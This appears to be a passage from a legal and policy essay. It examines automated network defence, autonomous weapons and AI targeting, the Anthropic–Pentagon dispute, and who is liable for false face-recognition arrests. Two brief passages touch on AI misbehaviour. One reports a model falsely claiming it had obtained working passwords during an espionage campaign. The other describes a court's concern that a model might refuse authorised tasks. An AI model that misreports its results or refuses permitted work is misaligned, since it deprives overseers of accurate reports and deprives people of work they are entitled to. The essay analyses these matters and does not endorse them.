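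- access for the other side, so that it can run the program with different inputs and see earlier outputs
- testimony, where it would help, from the people who designed the program or entered the data
- warnings to the jury, and for some kinds of machine evidence a requirement of corroboration.

Karnow and Roth would both require evidence that the machine is reliable. They differ mostly on how much the other side should be able to do beyond reading the test results. Roth's position is better for criminal cases. Suppose a program is right 99% of the time on ordinary photographs and 70% of the time on pictures as poor as the one from the shop. The defendant has a strong reason to test the program on poor pictures, which the vendor has little reason to do. If he can run the program himself, Karnow's test of reliability works as it should, because the jury hears about the program's record in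 cases like his.

Access costs money, but many cases can share the cost, as Citron pointed out about inspecting software. A state could pay an independent laboratory to test each program once at several levels of picture quality and publish the results. A defence lawyer could then look up the error rate for a picture like her client's, and ask for further tests only if his case was unusual.

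## Decisions faster than a person: network defence and weapons

The strongest practical argument for letting software act alone is that a person would sometimes decide too late. A laboratory may take months to test a face-search program for a court, but an intruder can spread through a company's network in half an hour, and a missile can hit a ship within a minute of appearing on its radar.

### How fast intruders move

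Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder taking over one machine and moving on to the next. CrowdStrike, a large American security software company, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm is too slow to stop the fastest intruder. She can stop the average one if she starts at once, but not if she has to check six false alarms first.

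Attackers also use AI to save time. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. At its busiest, the model sent several requests a second. (It also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.)

CrowdStrike has a reason to stress speed because it sells automated defences. Breakout time also covers only the start of an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the typical intruder in its 2024 cases had been inside the network for 11 days before anyone noticed. Speed is therefore a good argument for automating the first few minutes of a response, but not for automating the investigation that follows.

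### From the alarm to the restored account

Aurucci's *Applications and Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security* distinguishes systems that detect an intrusion and alert an administrator from systems that also block it. Many current products both alert and block.

1. **Detection.** Software on the laptop notices a program reading stored passwords. A minute later the laptop tries to connect to 40 other machines. Either event could be harmless, but together they push the score above the threshold.
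2. **Isolation.** The system cuts all the laptop's connections except the one to the security team. It leaves the laptop switched on, because turning it off would erase evidence in its memory.
3. **Blocking the account.** The intruder may already have the accountant's password and can use it from another machine, so the system disables her account. It also has to cancel her open sessions, since some services check a password only at login and would let the intruder carry on for an hour or so.
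4. **Restoration.** An analyst telephones the accountant in the morning. If the alarm was real, the team wipes the laptop and gives her a new password. If it was false, the team reconnects everything and records the mistake, so that it can adjust the threshold.

Microsoft says its automated version of the first three steps stops ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, in three minutes on average. The figure comes from the supplier and doesn't show how often the software isolates a machine unnecessarily. In 2018, Aurucci expected neural networks to recognise new attacks without false alarms, which is far too optimistic because real attacks are so rare.

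Isolating the accountant's computer by mistake at night may do no harm, but isolating a hospital's medication server could hurt patients within minutes. The security team should therefore decide beforehand which machines the software may isolate, and use narrower measures for the rest, such as blocking one suspicious connection. It should also limit how many accounts the software can disable at once. Otherwise, an attacker who knows that ten wrong passwords lock an account can do this to every account and lock out the whole company.

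Undoing an action can also take much longer than the action itself. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. No neural network caused the failure, but it shows why a team should practise restoring machines before calling an automatic action reversible.

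### When the software locks out the wrong person

In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's identity service had flagged their users' passwords as leaked and locked some users out. Microsoft said it had mistakenly stored some users' login tokens, and that cancelling those tokens as a precaution had set off the alerts. Administrators could restore access by marking the users as safe.

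An employee can usually appeal in this way to a help desk that knows her and wants her working again. But intruders use help desks too. The British retailer Marks & Spencer said the hackers who attacked it in 2025 got in by impersonating someone, and it expected the attack to cost about £300 million. So the help desk has to check who is calling. It can't do this by e-mailing an account the system has just locked, but a video call with the employee's manager would work for most people. Someone also needs the authority to restore access at night.

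Customers are often worse off. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken for a doctor to show his small son's infection. Google closed his account, and he lost his e-mail, his telephone number and years of photographs. The New York Times reported that Google refused to reopen the account even after the police had investigated and cleared him. He was appealing to the company that had made the mistake, and his business was worth almost nothing to it. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints about suspended accounts, and they may not reject those complaints by automated means alone.

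### Action on somebody else's computer

Some defenders want to go further and disable the machine an attack comes from. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 generally make it a crime to enter or impair a computer without authorisation, and neither has an exception for victims who retaliate. Members of Congress have proposed such an exception more than once since 2017, without success.

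The ban makes particular sense for automated systems. Attackers usually work through computers they have hijacked, so the machine sending malicious traffic to a bank may belong to a dentist or a hospital. The bank's software can identify the machine's address but not whether patients depend on it. If the software disables a hospital's machine, the bank can't restore it, and the hospital never agreed to bear that risk. But when the bank isolates its own laptop, it knows what the laptop is for, can reconnect it, and bears the consequences of a mistake itself.

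Attackers can also leave false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted traces that pointed to North Korea, and researchers needed time to recognise them as fake. The US and UK governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Software that retaliated within seconds might have hit the target the hackers intended.

Even slow, supervised action can go wrong. In 2014 Microsoft won control of internet domains belonging to a company called No-IP from an American court, because criminals were using some of them. No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service, though a judge had heard the request first. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant before removing intruders' back doors from hundreds of American mail servers, and a 2025 Japanese law lets the police and armed forces disable attackers' servers, normally after an independent body approves.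 A company under attack can usually protect itself by blocking the traffic at the edge of its own network while somebody seeks permission to act outside it.

### Judgement in the law of war

A warship's crew has even less time to react than a network's defenders. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second that appears 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 36 seconds. Since around 1980 American ships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. The need for speed justifies this automation reasonably well, because the target is a fast, unmanned object heading for the ship. But a missile-defence system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as in the fatal Patriot errors of 2003.

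An attacker usually chooses when to strike, so speed is a weaker reason to let a weapon pick its own targets in attack than in defence. Three rules of the law of war limit the choice of targets.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A network may recognise a tank very well, but it will have much more trouble telling whether a man carrying a rifle is a militant or a farmer guarding his sheep. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Enemy soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a wounded man crawling away can look much like a man crawling towards a firing position.

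Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that a bomb will probably kill four people in the house next door, but it can't measure the military advantage in the same units. The advantage also changes with time, since destroying a bridge may matter greatly the day before an offensive and hardly at all the day after. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties, a test that assumes a person considered the question.

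The third rule, precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, to warn them where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Machines could sometimes take better precautions than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait and look again. Calling off an attack is harder to automate, because the reason may be something nobody programmed the weapon to look for, such as an approaching funeral procession.

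A commander can make some of these judgements in advance, for example by ordering a weapon to attack only tanks in a certain valley for the next 20 minutes. A human still makes the judgement, but it is sound only while the facts behind it hold. It may be safe to assume they will hold for a radar station in a desert, but in a city they can change in less than a minute.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

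The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

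The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though people often cite it as if it did. American officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force varies with the weapon and the situation, and that deciding to deploy the weapon in a particular place can count as exercising it. On that reading, the commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in the valley has exercised that judgement.

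The 2023 text does require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field, and developers to test them under realistic conditions. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from the review, which is sensible given the 36 seconds. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

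The directive does not specify how much the commander must know about what the weapon will find, how long the weapon may search, or whether it may target people as well as vehicles. Because the directive is only a policy, the department can change it without asking Congress, and a civilian injured by an autonomous weapon can't sue under it.

### Software that recommends targets

Most documented uses of AI in recent wars involve software that recommends targets to people, which falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A person is then supposed to apply all three rules, but whether they actually do depends on how much time they have and what else they can check.

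In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army had used in Gaza. The officers said it rated how likely each resident was to be a militant and had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said a check had found about 10% of its identifications wrong, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours.

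The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under rules based on international law. Outsiders can't fully check either account. But if the officers were right, speed doesn't excuse such a short review. Deciding whether to strike people's homes is less urgent than stopping an incoming missile, and the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets. A reviewer who checks only a person's sex is also unlikely to catch the errors that matter, because people readily follow a machine that is usually right.

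American commanders have been more open about using such software. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February, and that people checked its suggestions. In the 2026 conflict with Iran the military again confirmed using AI and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The value of this human review depends on how much time and evidence the reviewers had. Armies could let an outside inspector see how long reviews take and how many suggestions people reject, while keeping the figures from the enemy.

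Some weapons fall between recommendation and autonomy. On many Ukrainian drones, the pilot selects a vehicle and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that the software raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

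There is less evidence of fully autonomous attacks on people. In 2021 UN investigators wrote that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone programmed to attack without a connection to its operator. The investigators didn't establish that it had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer replied that an operator has to choose the target.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

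Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

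In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at around two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week.

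Two Bot Mutiny summaries of the Guardian's reporting describe the governments' positions. *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) covers the weeks before the conference, and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) covers the outcome.

| Governments | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a binding treaty within a year |
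| A group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy | A strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 |
| United States | Voluntary norms, with each state applying existing law through its own controls |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and no mandate to "negotiate" |
| Israel | No timetable for a binding treaty |
| United Kingdom | Did not join the 50 states' call |

Supporters of a treaty had a clear majority, though its size depends on which position is counted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, while the Red Cross had counted more than 70 that wanted to start negotiations. Any party can still block a binding text in 2028, so the Swiss chairman was generous in calling the outcome a significant step forward.

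Russia and the United States are right that existing law applies. It prohibits weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, even without a new treaty. But it doesn't settle how long a weapon may search after a person last looked at the area, or how large that area may be. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limit the rest by place, duration and type of target. Soldiers and engineers could apply such limits much more easily than a rule that relies on the word "appropriate".

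Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. They did this with landmines in 1997, when most states agreed a ban without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, but it may not last when the powers most likely to use the weapon don't join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the landmine ban.

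### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even when no treaty limits a weapon, a supplier can try to limit it by contract. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic thought that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

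Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, objected that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. He has a point, since voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, who could change the terms as they pleased. But "lawful" excludes little in these two areas, so the contract restricted uses that the law allowed. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, and American agencies can obtain a good deal of personal data without a warrant.

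On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps invoke a law compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

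| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, and its motives don't matter |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
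| Notice and a chance to reply | Anthropic should have had them first | A chance to reply afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, two votes to one |

The judges disagreed partly about how much control a supplier keeps over a neural network. The department had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude, so its two restrictions were only written promises.

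The D.C. Circuit majority looked further ahead, answering that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

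Lin and Katsas were both correct about the technology, because Lin was describing installed models and Katsas was describing future ones. But every supplier shapes its next model through training, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having stated its limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

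Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted the department was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes uniforms from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement did if read literally.

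Lin applied the *Mathews* test to the question of notice and a hearing. She found a serious risk of error, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding about remote access if anyone had asked. She also saw no sign of urgency, since the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to move quickly, and held that Anthropic's later, unsuccessful request for reconsideration had made up for the missing notice under the statute. Lin's reasoning is stronger on this point, because the department controlled when any new model went into use, so waiting a week for a written reply would have exposed it to little danger.

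The two rulings are compatible. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the 2018 Act is broader and still lets the department exclude Claude. The court had already refused to suspend that exclusion in April, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to choose targets.

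On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force while the request is pending, as it still was in late November.

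## Who pays when the system is wrong

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract to argue about, but a person wrongly identified by a security system usually has no contract with the supplier or the agency, so he has to find a law that makes one of them pay. A mistaken arrest in Nevada is a good test because it involved a private company that ran the system, a police officer who relied on it and the city that employed the officer.

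On 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a long-distance UPS driver, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno. The casino's face-recognition software reported a "100% match" (a score, not a probability) with a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. Killinger says he showed the police several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle's registration, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*. Officer Richard Jager arrested him anyway. Killinger was detained for about half a day before his fingerprints cleared him, and he says he suffered bruises and shoulder pain.

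### The officer

Killinger sued Jager under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. To prove false arrest, he has to show that Jager lacked probable cause. Jager's pretrial testimony in January 2026 gave him unusually strong evidence. According to the amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager took full responsibility and said that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there had been none.

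In March Judge Miranda Du held that Jager had qualified immunity from the claim over the arrest itself, but Killinger's claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence continue. Immunity depends on what earlier cases would have made clear to a reasonable officer in 2023, so Jager's later opinion of his own conduct doesn't settle the question.

ID Tech reported that the detective in the Osorio case has so far failed to get immunity. He had applied for a warrant and had time to investigate first, which makes his alleged mistake harder to excuse. But Jager had a better chance of discovering his, because he had Killinger and his documents in front of him. Conneller (2026) notes in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* that the banned man was also shorter than Killinger, a difference that a face match can't reveal but measuring his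 height can.

Officers sometimes lose immunity over mistaken identity. The Institute for Justice's *4th Amendment Project* reports a 2025 ruling that denied immunity to officers in Broward County, Florida, who had arrested an innocent woman. But a court can grant immunity without deciding whether the arrest was unconstitutional. If courts keep doing this in face-match cases, officers can keep arguing that no earlier case ruled on an arrest like theirs.

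The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers in 44 large jurisdictions had personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases. Their employers paid the rest. Immunity therefore mainly protects the employer's budget rather than the officer's own finances, since Reno has no damages to reimburse if Jager owes none.

### The city and the state

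Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff suing a city under Section 1983 must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Employing the officer isn't enough. Poor training counts only if the city was "deliberately indifferent", meaning that it did nothing even though it knew, or it was obvious, that its training would lead to violations.

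Judge Du allowed Killinger to add Reno to his suit, but that doesn't mean he has proved this claim against the city. In *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, Burt (2026) identifies training as the main issue. Plaintiffs normally prove deliberate indifference by showing a pattern of similar violations that should have warned the city. Killinger has therefore asked for the names of 168 people whom Reno police cited or took away after the casino's software identified them. Conneller reports that the city objects on privacy grounds and says only 16 of these incidents came before Killinger's arrest.

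The city has a good point about the dates, because nobody in 2023 could have been warned by a mistake made in 2025. The 16 earlier incidents aren't necessarily mistakes. If the software was right all 16 times, they may have given the city false confidence. If it was wrong four times and someone at the department knew, Killinger has a strong case. He needs the names to find out, and a court could protect the other people's privacy by letting only the lawyers see the names.

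Killinger can also argue that the need for training was obvious even without a pattern of past violations. Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* describes a policy template from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, which states that face-search results aren't positive identification and don't establish probable cause without further investigation. The template is guidance rather than law, but a city that lets officers act on such matches would struggle to claim that the problem was unforeseen. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since supported his lawsuit, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*.

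Jager's immunity doesn't protect the city from liability, since it isn't a finding that the arrest was lawful. A jury verdict for an officer can do more damage to a claim against the city. The *Partridge Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review one federal circuit's rule that such a verdict automatically defeats the claim, and it argues that other circuits disagree. The rule seems wrong where the jury separately found that the city had violated someone's rights, as the petition says happened in that case.

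Section 1983 doesn't allow damages claims against a state, so people have to bring them under state law. The claimants in *Bauserman*, for example, relied on Michigan's constitution.

Most cases that succeed end in settlements, and the amounts vary widely. In 2024 Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 for a face-recognition arrest that kept him in custody for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, Kylese Perryman sought more than $250,000 over another face-recognition arrest and accepted $10,000 from Hennepin County that same year. His claim against the city of Bloomington continued.

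### The national government

If immigration agents had detained Killinger after a false match on Mobile Fortify, he would have needed a different law, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, to sue the government. The United States can't be sued for damages without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' wrongs roughly as a private employer would be under state law. A claimant must first file a claim with the agency within two years. If the case reaches court, a judge decides it without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

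The Federal Tort Claims Act originally excluded claims for false arrest, but in 1974 Congress allowed them for arrests by federal law-enforcement officers. The main remaining obstacle is the "discretionary function" exception, which bars claims over decisions where an official has a choice that involves weighing public policy, even if the official chooses badly. Buying an app and setting its threshold would probably qualify, but an agent's decision to ignore a valid passport would be harder to defend as policy. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), which arose from an FBI raid on the wrong house, the Supreme Court held that the 1974 amendment doesn't override this exception.

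An agency's internal rules can therefore decide a case, because an official has no discretion to do what a binding rule forbids. While Homeland Security's 2023 directive was in force, an agent who relied solely on a face match would have had difficulty claiming he was exercising discretion. If the department rescinded the directive, as EPIC alleges, it also made itself harder to sue. Claimants can still argue that nobody has discretion to violate the Constitution, but courts disagree about this.

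Suing a federal agent personally is very unlikely to succeed. Section 1983 covers only state and local officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional damages claim against a Border Patrol agent. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not help the family of someone a targeting system wrongly selects abroad, because it excludes claims that arise in foreign countries and claims that arise from combat.

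### The casino and the pharmacy

Private companies don't have qualified immunity. Killinger could claim that the casino imprisoned him without justification, or that it was negligent in trusting its software. Companies usually argue in defence that they reported an honest suspicion and the police made their own decision. That defence is weaker if the company's guards detained the person themselves or told the police that the identification was certain. The Peppermill settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether it was liable, and other casinos don't know how much such a mistake costs.

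Regulators can act when individual claims are too small or too hard to prove. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, filled the database with low-quality pictures and failed to train staff properly. The system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, one person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

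The FTC relied on its power over "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, so the FTC didn't have to prove that anyone was wrongfully arrested. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them.

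This was a serious penalty for the company, but the girl and the other customers got no money under the order. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so the order now restrains very little. Under the FTC's theory, buying a system without testing it is a wrong in itself. That makes the theory useful against other companies, but it doesn't give customers a right to sue.

### The vendor

The software vendor may have more money than the officer and more control over the error rate than anybody else. To win a negligence claim, a detained person would have to show that the vendor owed him a duty of care, that the vendor fell below a reasonable standard, perhaps by never testing the software on poor images, and that this caused his detention. The vendor will reply that it sold a source of leads and that an officer who ignored a driving licence caused the arrest. Decades of research on automation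 bias make the officer's mistake foreseeable, so this reply shouldn't be a complete defence.

American product-liability law sometimes lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages without proving negligence, but courts have often doubted that software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment wasn't a product under New Jersey law. More recently, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. A face-search program that a company sells to thousands of customers looks more like a product than a free scoring formula does, so a court could reach a different result from the one in *Rodgers*.

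A vendor that supplies the federal government may have another defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who had drowned in a helicopter blamed its escape hatch, which opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A vendor could try this defence if an agency ordered a particular threshold despite a warning. The defence would be harder to use for an ordinary commercial program that the agency bought, and courts disagree about whether it extends beyond military equipment.

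Plaintiffs usually sue the police. Robert Dillon is suing the Jacksonville Beach police, who obtained the warrant for his arrest, along with two sheriff's offices and the officers responsible, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*. One of the sheriff's offices operates the statewide face-search system, so his suit could show whether a public body that supplies searches to others is liable for how they use the results.

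### What a contract can move

Vendors also protect themselves by contract. One of Rite Aid's suppliers expressly refused to guarantee that its face recognition was accurate. Such a clause binds the customer but not someone wrongly jailed because of the system, who never agreed to it. It does affect how much of that person's compensation the customer can recover from the vendor. If a city pays him $300,000 and its contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $40,000, the city bears at least $260,000. The vendor then has little financial reason to reduce its error rate, though it may still fear losing customers.

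The litigation over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 shows the same arrangement on a larger scale. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the "single-digit millions". They also blamed Delta for taking days longer than its competitors to recover.

Delta sued in Georgia, arguing that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a failure to take even slight care, and contracts and courts often exclude it from liability caps. In May 2025 a judge let this claim and some others proceed, relying partly on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike could have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. The judge decided only that Delta had a case to argue. Delta could afford to sue, but a small firm with $20,000 in losses would probably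 spend more on lawyers than it could recover.

People who had no contract with CrowdStrike did worse. Passengers sued it over cancelled flights, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that the law deregulating airlines barred it. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Customers therefore bore most of the loss from a mistake they couldn't have prevented.

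A cap on liability can be fair. A security vendor that had to insure every customer's entire business would charge far more, and a large airline can judge its own exposure better than the vendor can. This reasoning works for two companies that negotiated a price, but not for someone the software misidentifies, who got no discount for bearing the risk.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a point disputed in the United States. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older systems generally stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was unclear, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new one. The new directive excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

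An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

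A further presumption, particularly well suited to neural networks, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A false match doesn't by itself prove a defect, because even an excellent system produces some. A claimant would do better to show that the vendor recommended too low a threshold, or that the software confused people from his ethnic group far more often than people from other groups. The presumption about safety rules will help less until December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems start to apply.

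A more basic difficulty is that the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and even then excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Loss of liberty isn't on the list. The preamble adds that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own. Had the Reno arrest happened in Munich, the result would look like this:

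| What the detained man suffers | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Half a day in a cell | No |
| Humiliation, with no medical diagnosis | Not by itself |
| A shoulder injury from the arrest | Yes, if the defect caused the arrest |
| Post-traumatic stress that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, on the same condition |
| Lost wages | Only if they result from such an injury |

So a bruised shoulder could make someone eligible for compensation, even though the main harm from the mistake was the detention. The directive also places liability on manufacturers and some others in the supply chain. A police force that merely uses the software isn't liable under it, but one that substantially modifies the network, perhaps by retraining it, might count as a manufacturer.

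### The liability proposal the EU dropped

The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, courts would have presumed that it had. The proposal covered agencies as well as manufacturers and let each country decide which kinds of damage counted.

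In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups and some governments thought the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Critics suspected that the Commission was giving in to American pressure, but the Commission denied this.

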